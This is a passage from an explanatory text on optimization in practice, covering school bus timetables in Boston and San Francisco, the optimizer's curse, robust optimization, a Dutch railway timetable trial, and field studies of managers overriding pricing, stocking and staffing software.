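Even a substantial weight might have produced a bad timetable if the penalty had the wrong shape. Under a penalty on total hours of change, moving one school by two hours counts the same as moving four schools by half an hour each. Squaring each change would make the penalty for the two-hour move four times the combined penalty for the half-hour moves. Wu's proposed one-hour limit for every school would have ruled out the two-hour move. Neither the researchers nor the district published an estimate of how many buses such a limit would have required. It would probably have reduced the savings, but not necessarily the gains for teenagers. Bertsimas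 and his colleagues found that Boston could reduce both early high school starts and late elementary finishes at little or no cost.

### Whose interests prevailed?

Protesters and many outside commentators thought the plan had left out something important. Changing a child's school day affects parents' jobs, childcare and the family's sleep, and the district's transport budget includes none of these effects. One Boston elementary school charged $325 a month per child for after-school care. At that price, ten months of care for about 3,700 extra children would cancel a saving of $12 million. Some families whose children currently finished after 4:00 would have needed less care, so the net effect is uncertain, but the model did not include either increases or decreases in childcare costs.

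Others think the aims were right and that the families who stood to lose had more influence. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* describes how Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab came round to this view. He had co-written a newspaper article that blamed the school officials for the plan. The researchers then showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although only about 15% of families in the school system were white. The old timetable had favoured better-off areas, so any fairer one was bound to take popular times away from some of them. Families who would have gained probably paid less attention. Ito thought most people would have supported the plan if they had understood its aims, though he doubted that privileged families would have given up good start times voluntarily.

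The photograph of people at a meeting doesn't show who would have suffered most. The Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, also opposed the plan, along with two groups that work with minority and immigrant communities. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, they argued that parents of colour were more likely to have low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. Even if early dismissals were shared equally, they would be harder on a parent who loses wages than on one who can work from home. The groups added that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary students, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goodman's figure of 54%, which covers students of all ages, because the plan may have given most of the popular times to older students.

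After the district paused the plan, the civil rights groups repeated their support for later high school starts in the *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, and asked for a way to introduce them with less disruption to students' jobs, activities and care of younger siblings. Given their position and Chang's admission, a missing aim better explains why the timetable failed. Unequal influence may better explain why the district then gave up on changing start times and left the old inequalities in place, when it could have adjusted the weights and tried again. Goodman warns that more stability would have meant less equality. A frontier could have shown how much less, but families never saw one while the decision was open. The Boston Globe published an interactive version of the trade-offs in 2018, months after the district had dropped the plan.

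### San Francisco's start times

In December 2020, San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with the same kind of problem. A new California law required middle schools to start no earlier than 8:00 and high schools no earlier than 8:30 by autumn 2022. Before the pandemic, the district's schools had started at as many as 18 different times. Delarue worked with Martin and Zhen Lian, and the three describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

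Delarue had concluded from Boston that letting people who knew the schools explore what was possible mattered more than finding the cheapest timetable. The researchers therefore used a simpler estimate of bus costs. According to *Optimization for School Schedules*, an article from Delarue's business school, UVA Darden, this cut the time to produce a timetable from 30 minutes to tens of seconds. In a two-hour meeting, officials could see 240 timetables at 30 seconds each, compared with about four using the Boston method. The simpler estimate might miss the cheapest timetable, but it was good enough to rule out any that would greatly increase bus costs.

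The researchers narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good timetables and put them in a Google spreadsheet, where officials ticked boxes to add conditions and saw the best timetables that remained. Officials could discover what they wanted by comparing plans with similar costs, much as Brill, Chang and Hopkins had proposed nearly forty years earlier. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) explains that officials could also see how each timetable would affect community preferences and existing routines.

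Officials chose a timetable under which many neighbouring elementary schools finished at the same time, so that their teachers could train together. This aim had little to do with buses, and an analyst working alone might never have thought to include it. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* also uses a mathematical model of how researchers and officials work together to argue that delays arise when the two groups keep waiting for each other. It concludes that letting officials test ideas without the researchers saves more time than making either group faster. A separate project on drawing school zones, *Optimization Meets Participation*, uses a similar cycle, in which people revise their goals after looking at possible maps.

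San Francisco settled on its new school start times by April 2021 and introduced them that autumn. Schools started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, and the district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on buses. In a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff, a majority of the elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. The new timetable covered all 133 schools, so a city can change most of its start times at once without provoking a backlash like Boston's.

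However, San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. State law required later starts, so opponents could not simply demand that nothing change. Students had also been learning from home during the pandemic, and many families' routines had already broken down. The researchers had no similar district without the spreadsheet for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the approval was due to the tool and how much to the timing.

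## Protecting a plan against wrong numbers

San Francisco's officials used rough cost estimates to choose among thousands of timetables. Even if such estimates are right on average, the plan that looks cheapest will probably cost more than estimated. An analyst can correct for this or look for a plan that still does tolerably well when some of the numbers are wrong.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a manager is comparing three suppliers, each of which would actually cost 100. Each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too low or 10 too high, so no estimate is biased. The lowest of the three is 90 unless all of them are too high, which happens one time in eight. On average, the manager expects to pay 92.5 but pays 100. With ten suppliers, the lowest estimate is almost always 90.

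James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their main example, someone chooses the option with the highest of three estimates, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This gap shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. An error in their simulation made the gap appear to shrink much faster than it does, and they published new figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

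| Gap between one true value and the next | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1. The correct figure is more than twice that, so even someone who usually picks the best option should expect less from it than estimated.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the disappointment also grows with the number of options. An optimization model may compare billions of plans. If some of its prices are mistakenly low, the cheapest plan will tend to include large purchases at those prices.

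Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand about options of that kind. When both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, it takes a simple form:

corrected estimate = typical value + *k* × (estimate − typical value)

*k* = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of the error)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. A noisier estimate has a smaller *k*, so the correction moves it further towards the typical value. Suppose a firm's past projects saved 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and it must now choose between two new projects.

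| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated saving | 25 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 5 | 20 |
| *k* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected saving | 22 | 16 |

Project B looked much better only because its estimate was so rough. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) argues that choosing by corrected estimates leads to better decisions as well as better forecasts. That is true here, but if the two estimates had been equally reliable, the correction would have lowered both savings estimates and left the ranking unchanged.

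The typical value can be hard to estimate. A company that runs hundreds of randomized tests on its website can calculate it from past results, but a city redesigning its bus network for the first time has few to use. The correction also depends on estimates being too high as often as they are too low. In the invented shop, the stated cost of on-call hours is always too low because it omits lost sales, and adjusting for random error would not fix this.

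### When a better forecast gives a worse plan

More accurate forecasts would seem to be the obvious cure for wrong numbers. But a forecast can be accurate overall and still be wrong about which plan is best. Bennouna, Amin and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Misspecification in Contextual Optimization*, give an example with three options that really cost 1, 2 and 2. The forecaster has a crude model that can produce only two forecasts:

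| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice | True cost of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 1 | 2 | 2 | Option 1 | 1 |
| Forecast A | 10 | 1.1 | 1 | Option 3 | 2 |
| Forecast B | 1 | 3 | 100 | Option 1 | 1 |

Forecast A is far more accurate than Forecast B by the usual statistical measure, but it leads to the wrong choice. Forecast B is wildly wrong about option 3, but this does no harm because nobody should choose that option anyway.

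Bennouna and colleagues therefore fit the forecasting model to minimize the true cost of the decisions it leads to. In their computer experiments, this did better than standard methods when the model matched reality fairly poorly. Earlier research they review suggests that ordinary forecasting works at least as well when the model can represent reality accurately. Their method learns from records of past costs, so it would not help the shop if those records covered only wages.

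### Planning for the worst case

Robust optimization does without a single best forecast. The modeller instead states a range for each uncertain number, or more generally an uncertainty set *U*, which contains every combination of numbers that the plan has to withstand. The model is then:

minimize the highest cost that the plan could have for any numbers in *U*

subject to every constraint holding for all numbers in *U*

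For example, a bakery might need 100 sacks of flour. Ten mills each quote 10 a sack, but any of them may raise its price to 12 after the bakery orders. An eleventh mill guarantees 10.5. If the uncertainty set *U* allows all ten mills to raise their prices, buying from them could cost 1,200, so the robust plan is to buy from the eleventh mill for 1,050.

This is very cautious, because the ten mills may never all raise their prices in the same year. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas, who later led the work on Boston's school buses, and Melvyn Sim proposed a limit on how many numbers can be wrong at once. If the limit is Γ (the Greek capital gamma), then:

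worst-case cost = cost at the stated prices + sum of the Γ largest possible increases

Suppose the bakery buys ten sacks from each of the ten mills, so that each price rise adds 20 to the bill. With a limit of two price rises, the worst case is 1,040, and the ten mills are the better choice. With a limit of three, it is 1,060, and the guaranteed price is better. The limit also favors spreading the order, since buying all 100 sacks from one of the ten mills could still cost 1,200. An ordinary linear program would assign both ways of buying the same cost, 10 a sack.

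The right limit depends on why prices rise. If each mill has an independent 10% chance of raising its price, more than two will raise prices only about 7% of the time. But if all the mills raise prices together after a bad harvest, which happens one year in ten, a limit of two would leave the bakery paying 1,200 once a decade, even though each mill's chance of raising its price is still 10%.

### Tests on 90 linear programs

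Wrong numbers can make a plan more expensive or even impossible to carry out. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that researchers use to test solvers. Many of the coefficients, such as 8.598819, probably describe industrial processes that nobody can measure so exactly.

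*Robust optimization* (2002), a later survey by the two researchers, describes their test. They treated coefficients that were simple fractions, and all coefficients in equality constraints, as exact. They computed the usual optimum for each program, then changed the remaining coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 programs, the original optimum then violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount.

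One constraint from a program called PILOT4 helps explain how such small errors can do so much damage. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) print it in full, along with the optimum, in *Robust Optimization*. The constraint requires an amount of about 104,958, minus other amounts totaling about 104,935, to be at least 23.4, and the optimum meets this exactly. If the coefficients of the subtracted amounts are all 0.1% too low, the true result falls by about 105, more than four times the required amount. Random errors of up to 0.1% broke the constraint in half of the trials, and in 18% of all trials the plan fell short by more than 150% of the required amount.

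Optimization makes this kind of failure more likely because it uses up any slack that would improve the objective. Restoring enough slack to protect these programs against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%. With errors of 1%, the usual optimum could badly break a constraint in 27 programs, and protecting against such errors worsened the objective by up to 10% in some cases.

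A robust plan can look worse than the ordinary optimum on paper but perform much better when the numbers are slightly wrong. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings and tried to minimize its sensitivity in unwanted directions, on a scale where the wanted signal is about 1. The ordinary optimum had a sensitivity of 0.018, but when they simulated errors of up to 0.1% in the settings of the rings, this rose to between 97 and 536, which made the antenna useless. A robust design had a sensitivity of 0.065 without the errors and about the same with them.

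All of this evidence comes from computation. Nobody built the antenna or ran a factory on the robust plans, and the researchers chose the size of the errors. The tests show that an optimum can be fragile and that protecting it sometimes worsens the objective value only slightly, but a modeller would have to check both for any new problem.

### The shop's hidden cost

The shop pays 20 for a regular hour and 18 for an on-call hour. Suppose its modeller suspects that on-call hours also have a hidden cost of between 0 and 5 an hour. In the worst case an on-call hour costs 23, so the robust plan is 100 regular hours, which is also the right plan if the hidden cost is 5.

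| Plan | Cost if hidden cost is 0 | Cost if hidden cost is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 regular hours | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 regular, 40 on-call | 1,920 | 2,120 |
| 100 on-call hours | 1,800 | 2,300 |

Planning for the worst case ignores how likely it is. If the hidden cost were 5 in one week out of five and zero otherwise, on-call hours would cost 19 on average, and using them would save money over a year. A less cautious rule is to minimize the maximum regret, where regret is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the true numbers. The regular roster could cost up to 200 more than the best plan and the on-call roster up to 300 more, but the mixed roster would cost at most 120 more.

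Either rule helps only if the modeller thought of the hidden cost. A modeller who doubted only the wages might allow each to be 5% higher or lower. The worst-case wages are then 21 for a regular hour and 18.9 for an on-call hour, and the robust plan is 100 on-call hours. Raising both wages by 30% as a precaution gives 26 and 23.4, and the same plan. That plan would still lose the shop 500 in sales.

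Ben-Tal and colleagues state explicitly that their method treats a model's structure as known and only its data as uncertain, and that it guarantees nothing if the true numbers lie outside the uncertainty set. Leaving a term out of the model in effect fixes its coefficient at zero, with no allowance for error. Robust optimization therefore protects against wrong numbers in a model but not against missing terms.

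Spare capacity is a partial exception. Ben-Tal and colleagues mention that engineers often make the bars of a railway bridge 30% to 50% thicker than their calculations require. A thicker bar can also carry loads that nobody thought of, just as ten spare minutes in a bus timetable will absorb a delay from any cause. But this works only when the forgotten factor uses the same capacity. Spare minutes in the timetable don't help a parent who has to leave work when school finishes at 1:30.

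### Uncertain weights

The uncertain numbers may be the weights on different aims. Preference-robust optimization considers every set of weights that fits what people have said they want, rather than a single set, and looks for a plan that does acceptably under all of them. This is mathematically close to ordinary robust optimization, which already allows the objective's coefficients to vary.

The invented school district had three timetables and a weight *p*, the amount it would pay to spare one child a large change in start time. Suppose the board can say only that *p* lies between $500 and $1,500. A higher *p* never lowers the score of any plan, so the worst case is always $1,500, and planning for it simply gives the most generous weight control of the decision. Regret is more informative:

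| Plan | Regret if *p* is $500 | Regret if *p* is $1,500 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Middle | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Gentle | $4 million | 0 | $4 million |

The middle plan is a compromise that no weighted sum would have produced, but it has the smallest maximum regret, so a board unsure of its priorities has a reason to choose it.

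The analyst can narrow the range by asking people to compare pairs of plans. Given the plans' scores, someone who prefers the middle plan to the cheap one has a *p* of at least about $1,333, and someone who prefers it to the gentle one has a *p* of at most $800. A board member could sensibly hold both preferences, and then no value of *p* fits. That suggests the objective has the wrong form or is missing an aim. Even if the answers fit some range of weights, the list of aims may still be incomplete. Boston could have tried every possible weight on bus costs and teenagers' start times without learning how much families would mind a two-hour change.

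### The timetable trial on the Zaanlijn

Netherlands Railways (NS) provides rare field evidence, though for stochastic rather than robust optimization. A stochastic model uses probabilities and usually minimizes an average, while a robust model uses a range and guards against the worst case within it. Ben-Tal and colleagues point out that probabilities mean more to someone who plays a lottery every week than to someone with a single pension. A railway runs its timetable every day, so an average suits it well. Its worst case might be a broken overhead line, and a timetable with enough slack for that would be too slow to be worth running.

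Timetables include slack, as extra running time for each train and gaps between trains, and planners have to decide where to put it. In *Stochastic Improvement of Cyclic Railway Timetables*, Kroon, Dekker and colleagues (2006) begin with a train that makes two identical trips, with one minute of slack to divide between them. If random disturbances average a minute on each trip, the best division gives 0.8 minutes to the first trip and 0.2 to the second. A delay on the first trip often makes the train late on the second as well, so preventing it reduces lateness on both. This division reduces delay by only about 3% compared with an equal split, but the gain can be larger on a real network, where trains also delay one another.

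For a real network, the researchers estimated typical disturbances from records of train movements and used them to simulate 20 days of traffic. The model then moved the slack around to find the timetable with the lowest delay:

minimize the average weighted delay of all arrivals on all simulated days

subject to minimum running times, safe gaps between trains, and a fixed total of slack

NS officially measured punctuality as the share of trains arriving less than three minutes late. By that measure, a six-minute delay counts the same as a twenty-minute one, and a two-minute delay doesn't count at all, even though it can make the train three or more minutes late at the next station. The researchers therefore minimized average delay and gave extra weight to delays of more than three minutes.

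In simulations of the network north of Amsterdam, official punctuality rose from 86.7% to 92.4%, even when no running time could change by more than a minute. The new timetable still beat the old one when the researchers made the disturbances up to 30% larger or smaller than they had assumed. But a timetable optimized for 20 simulated days may partly fit the peculiarities of those days, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. A trial on the railway avoids this problem because it tests the timetable against delays that weren't used to choose it.

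From late May to late July 2006, NS ran the Zaanlijn, the line between Den Helder and Amsterdam, on a timetable from the model. The line had been notorious for delays for several years. The total extra running time stayed the same, and passengers' journey times hardly changed.

| Share of trains on time | Zaanlijn | All of the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 weeks of 2006 | 79.4% | 86.5% |
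| Eight weeks of the trial | 85.4% | 84.8% |

The line went from 7.1 percentage points below the national figure to 0.6 above it. This is encouraging for a change that cost almost nothing, but the experiment covered only one line for eight weeks and compared it with an earlier season. Kroon and colleagues warn that staff may have performed better because an experiment was under way. Some of the researchers also worked for NS or ProRail, which manages the tracks. The researchers found, as they had expected, that the new timetable helped with small disturbances but gave no clear advantage on days with major disruption.

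The model left out the connections that crews make between trains, because these don't repeat every hour. A few years earlier, NS had considered such connections important enough to restrict them, which provoked a strike. Any delays that late crews caused during the trial counted in the results, and punctuality still improved. Slack can absorb delays caused by late drivers even if the model used to place it leaves drivers out. The trial could not show whether a model that included crews would have placed the slack better.

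## Letting people review and override the plan

Robust optimization can't account for a cost that nobody put in the model, but a person reviewing the plan may notice it, as the manager of the invented shop might notice the lost sales. Some UPS drivers could still find better routes than ORION after years of improvements to the software. Many organizations therefore let people change what the software recommends.

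| Design | How it would work in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | No roster takes effect until the manager accepts it | It takes time, and a busy manager may approve without looking |
| Edits within limits | The manager may change up to ten hours | It rules out large corrections |
| Exception list | The manager sees only rosters that break a rule, such as having more than 30 on-call hours | It misses faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
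| Free override | The roster takes effect by default, but the manager may change anything | It lets in habits and private aims along with knowledge |

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, a 2025 experiment on pricing software, mentions real examples of two of these designs. Some hotels use algorithms only to recommend room prices to a manager. A large online retailer lets its algorithms set prices by default, and people step in only to overwrite those prices.

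Approving every decision takes a long time when there are many. At the start of the winter sales in 2010, managers at the Spanish fashion chain Zara had more than 200 price categories to review each week, which would take over three hours at a minute each. Reviewing only a list of exceptions saves most of that time. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) recall two failures of automatic pricing: a textbook on sale for $23 million, and thousands of products priced at a penny, which cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A rule that held back any price far outside the usual range would probably have caught both. A similar rule would not have flagged the shop's roster unless someone already suspected that on-call hours were a problem.

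Review should improve a plan when the reviewer knows something the model lacks and benefits when the organization does. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved on forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when others pressured them or their incentives were wrong. For example, a buyer who earns a bonus for full shelves may use their knowledge of the market to keep shelves full, even when the retailer would do better with less stock.

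### Costs that the workers noticed

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 combinations of item and store at five branches of a supermarket chain. Software recommended how much to order, and managers could change the amounts. Managers consistently corrected the system by moving orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones, which its designers could copy.

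The software had ignored the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from having more items in stock. The managers' changes depended on factors such as an item's shelf space and the size of a case compared with average demand, which is consistent with their correcting for these omissions. The researchers then used the pattern of changes to adjust the software's orders, which spread the handling work more evenly than the managers' orders had, with about the same average stock. Once the calculation included the missing cost the managers had found, they no longer had to correct each order by hand.

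At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, warehouse workers get instructions from software that was designed mainly to fill boxes well. It tells them which box to use for an order and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, usually by switching to a larger box. Sometimes they had information that the software lacked and a better solution. In other cases they couldn't follow the instructions exactly, or didn't want to. A tight arrangement calculated by software may take a worker several attempts to pack, and a measure of empty space doesn't include that time.

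The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to make the workers obey. For two weeks in 2018, they randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. According to Northwestern University's summary of the study, the trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages the model had picked out, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

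The time saved is the more informative result, because software could end all switching by recommending an enormous box for everything. A university news article, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. About 70% of the packages the algorithm picked out would have stayed in the original box anyway, so any larger boxes recommended for those would have wasted cardboard.

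### Why the system's own objective can't score an override

Zara's pricing tool recalculated its revenue forecast whenever a manager changed a price. This looks like a fair way to score the change, but it is almost certain to count against the manager. A recommended plan that is truly optimal has the lowest cost of all feasible plans on the model's own numbers. For any other feasible plan, therefore:

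cost of changed plan − cost of recommended plan ≥ 0

The best score an override can get is zero, however wise it was. Suppose a supermarket's software minimizes the cost of holding stock, and a manager orders some goods two days early to avoid paying overtime at the weekend (the figures are invented):

| | Recommended order | Manager's order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of holding stock | 60 | 75 |
| Overtime for unpacking | 40 | 0 |
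| Total | 100 | 75 |

The software would report a loss of 15, even though the manager had saved the store 25. A head office that ranked managers by this report would penalize the ones who corrected the model most.

An override can score better than the recommended plan on the system's own objective if the recommended plan was not optimal, which is possible with a heuristic such as ORION's. It can also score better if the analyst recalculates both plans afterwards using actual demand instead of the forecast. This recalculation is a good test of whether the manager predicted demand better than the software did, but it does not count avoided overtime as a benefit, because overtime is not in the objective.

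A better way to judge an override is by the outcome the organization originally wanted, measured afterward with the omitted costs included. For the supermarket, this would be profit after handling costs. Someone also has to estimate what would have happened without the override. Ordinary records are as poor a guide to this as to the effect of staffing on sales, because people tend to override the plan in unusual circumstances.

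### Two experiments with car parts

An American car parts retailer solved this problem by ignoring some of its buyers' overrides. Its software flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how two researchers, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested whether the buyers were right. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random.

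Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect can be negative despite that gain because most car parts are not new. If new products earned 5% of the profit, for example, the overrides would have cut profit on everything else by about 7%. Allowing overrides only on new products would have raised total profit by about 1%.

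The researchers' explanation is that new parts have no sales history for the software to use, but buyers can ask suppliers about demand. Owners of cars under warranty get parts through dealers, who buy from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees demand before independent retailers do. Interviews confirmed that buyers and suppliers often exchanged this information.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had a more favourable result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports that letting merchants override the demand forecasts behind an inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% compared with using the algorithm alone. The algorithm still decided how much to stock, whereas buyers in the earlier trial had reversed the final decision. It makes sense to let people supply what they know and leave the arithmetic to the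 computer, but neither experiment compared the two designs, so other differences may explain the results.

Even a well-informed merchant can make a forecast worse. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele shows why with a formula for the variance of the forecast error after someone adjusts the forecast:

new variance = variance of old error + variance of adjustment + 2 × covariance of old error and adjustment

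The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment reduces the variance only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the adjustment. In the experiment, the noise in the merchants' adjustments added about 2,361 to the variance, but their knowledge removed about 4,130 through the covariance term.

The appendix also shows why forecast accuracy is a poor substitute for profit. Among established products, the average forecast error hardly changed. The merchants seem to have improved forecasts for higher-earning products and worsened them for lower-earning ones, although neither change was statistically clear. An average that counts every product equally hides this difference. The effect on profit was clearer, as profit rose on the higher-earning established products and did not change significantly on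 the rest.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The 10% of products with the highest gross margin over the previous year produced 66% of the total gain from overrides, and the top 20% produced 97%. Overrides reduced profit in some of the groups with lower gross margins. The chain could therefore have kept nearly all the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top 20%, about 3,500 products, and leaving the rest to the software.

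Ignoring overrides at random also discards some good ones. At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms price most products and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there. In one, the company blocked only the overrides it predicted would do badly. This loses less of the managers' knowledge than random blocking, but it requires enough results from earlier overrides to make the prediction.

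### Zara's clearance sales

Zara's managers overrode the company's software largely out of habit. Before 2008 they divided the remaining stock of a group of products by its current weekly sales to estimate how many weeks it would take to sell out, and cut the price if the clearance sale would end before then. They also liked to merge groups of products at a single price, which gave them fewer decisions to make.

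Setting prices to clear the shelves can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and can sell 70 of them at €50 or all 100 at €30. The lower price clears the shelves but brings in €3,000, while the higher price brings in €3,500. Zara's new tool forecast demand and recommended the prices that would maximize revenue. In a pilot in two countries in 2008, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

When Zara extended the tool to other countries, managers often ignored it. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override its prices. Franchise companies could set prices as they liked.

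| Managers' choices, winter sales 2010 | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were more likely to override the tool when stock was selling slowly, as one would expect if they were still following the old rule. When managers overrode it, they also merged more prices than it advised. Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, which the tool was maximizing, so they had a reason to want the same thing. The data can't prove that the overrides came from habit. A hidden cost of unsold stock would also make managers cut prices on slow sellers, but the researchers rule out a conflict between the tool and the managers' own costs or incentives.

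Zara tried to change the managers' minds without taking away their discretion. In 2011 it began showing clearance revenue on the screen as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no significant effect, perhaps because managers couldn't tell whether a given figure was good. In 2012 Zara added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate for managers of Zara's own stores.

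Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomized trial. The comparison group was the managers of Zara's own stores, who had also helped design the new screen. This may have made the effect look smaller than it was. The franchise managers who had followed the tool least improved by 15 points, while those who had followed it most fell by almost 5. Extreme figures tend to move back towards the average, so some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the new screen.

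Revenue relative to stock was also higher in 2013 than in 2010, but many other things could have changed in those three years. The best evidence that Zara's managers should have followed the tool more often is still the 2008 pilot, because it measured revenue. Following a tool more often is an improvement only if its recommendations are better than the managers' overrides. The supermarket managers also made the same kind of change repeatedly, and they were right to make it.

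### Amazon's warehouse managers

Amazon has been testing software that decides how many people should work in each part of a warehouse. In July 2026, Business Insider reported that some managers were ignoring its recommendations or asking engineers to switch it off. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, describes internal documents in which Amazon admitted that some warehouses were overstaffed and that people had hidden hours by editing time records. Amazon hoped the software would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

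The managers' reasons were mixed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter summary, mentions complaints that the software recommended staff cuts after a brief slowdown and pulled workers away from urgent areas. One manager asked whether it accounted for workers' height and strength. These complaints are about missing information, and Amazon could check them. But according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, managers also distrusted recommendations that might leave too few people in their own area and lower its productivity. A manager judged on one area has a reason to keep staff there even when another area needs them more. McKean found the same problem of scope in his delivery department.

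One internal document argued that Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations, and another set enforcement as the goal for 2026. The first point is partly right, because nobody learns how a plan would have worked if managers always change it. But Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and compare the results, much as the car-parts retailer did. If Amazon enforced them everywhere, it could not tell when managers would have been right to change them.

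An Amazon spokesperson said that the story's premise was incorrect, that the company was testing the software in only a few American warehouses, and that managers still made the final decisions. Amazon also said that the reported problems were neither widespread nor persistent and that some of the quotations came from an early planning document.

### Deciding who may override what

An organization can start by asking everyone who changes a plan to choose a reason from a short list, with space for a comment. It should also save the recommended plan, the changed plan and the information available at the time. The recorded reason is only a clue, since a manager protecting a bonus is unlikely to admit it and someone following a habit may sincerely believe in it.

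| Reason for the override | What the results would tend to show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model omits a cost | The change helps wherever that cost arises | Add the cost to the model |
| The person has newer or local information | The change helps in particular cases, such as new products | Keep discretion there, or collect the information |
| Habit | The change follows an old rule and does harm | Show the result that matters beside a familiar figure |
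| Distrust | The person rejects good and bad recommendations alike | Run a trial and publish the results |
| The person's own target | One department gains and the organization loses | Change the target |

When overrides reveal a missing cost, analysts can sometimes estimate its size from the changes themselves, by inverse optimization.

The organization can then measure the effect of overrides by cancelling a small random share of them and comparing profit, or whatever else it wants from the plan, with and without the override. It should never cancel an override that someone makes for safety, such as moving a bus stop so that children don't have to cross a multilane road. For those overrides, it has to rely on people examining the reasons.

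A fair test needs a lot of data. Suppose one kind of override comes up every week in each shop of a chain and adds 50 to the shop's weekly profit, which has a standard deviation of 200. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 16 × (200 ÷ 50)² = 256 shop-weeks with the override and as many without it. One shop would need almost ten years, but fifty shops could finish in about ten weeks. A small organization may have to settle for discussing individual cases.

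The organization can then grant or narrow discretion by type of case. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found that people's adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially if the change was large. A firm with the same pattern might ask for evidence before anyone raises a forecast but let people lower one freely. Capping the size of every adjustment would block many of the most useful ones. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which surveyed 149 forecasters, concluded that many organizations would forecast better if they followed basic principles such as limiting adjustments.

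People's discretion to override the plan should also change as the cases change. A car part that is new this year will have a sales history in a few years, so the buyer's conversations with suppliers will then add less to the forecast. The retailer can see when this happens by continuing to cancel a few overrides at random.

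## Learning the objective from plans people accepted

When people keep overriding a plan in the same way, their choices may show what the objective lacks. UPS used this idea informally when it used past deliveries to set limits on each customer's place in a route. Inverse optimization does this systematically. It assumes that the plans people chose or accepted were the best available, or close to it, and finds an objective function that would make this true.

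### Miles and left turns

Suppose routing software minimizes distance, and a driver rejects its route for a longer one with fewer left turns (the figures are invented):

| | Miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|
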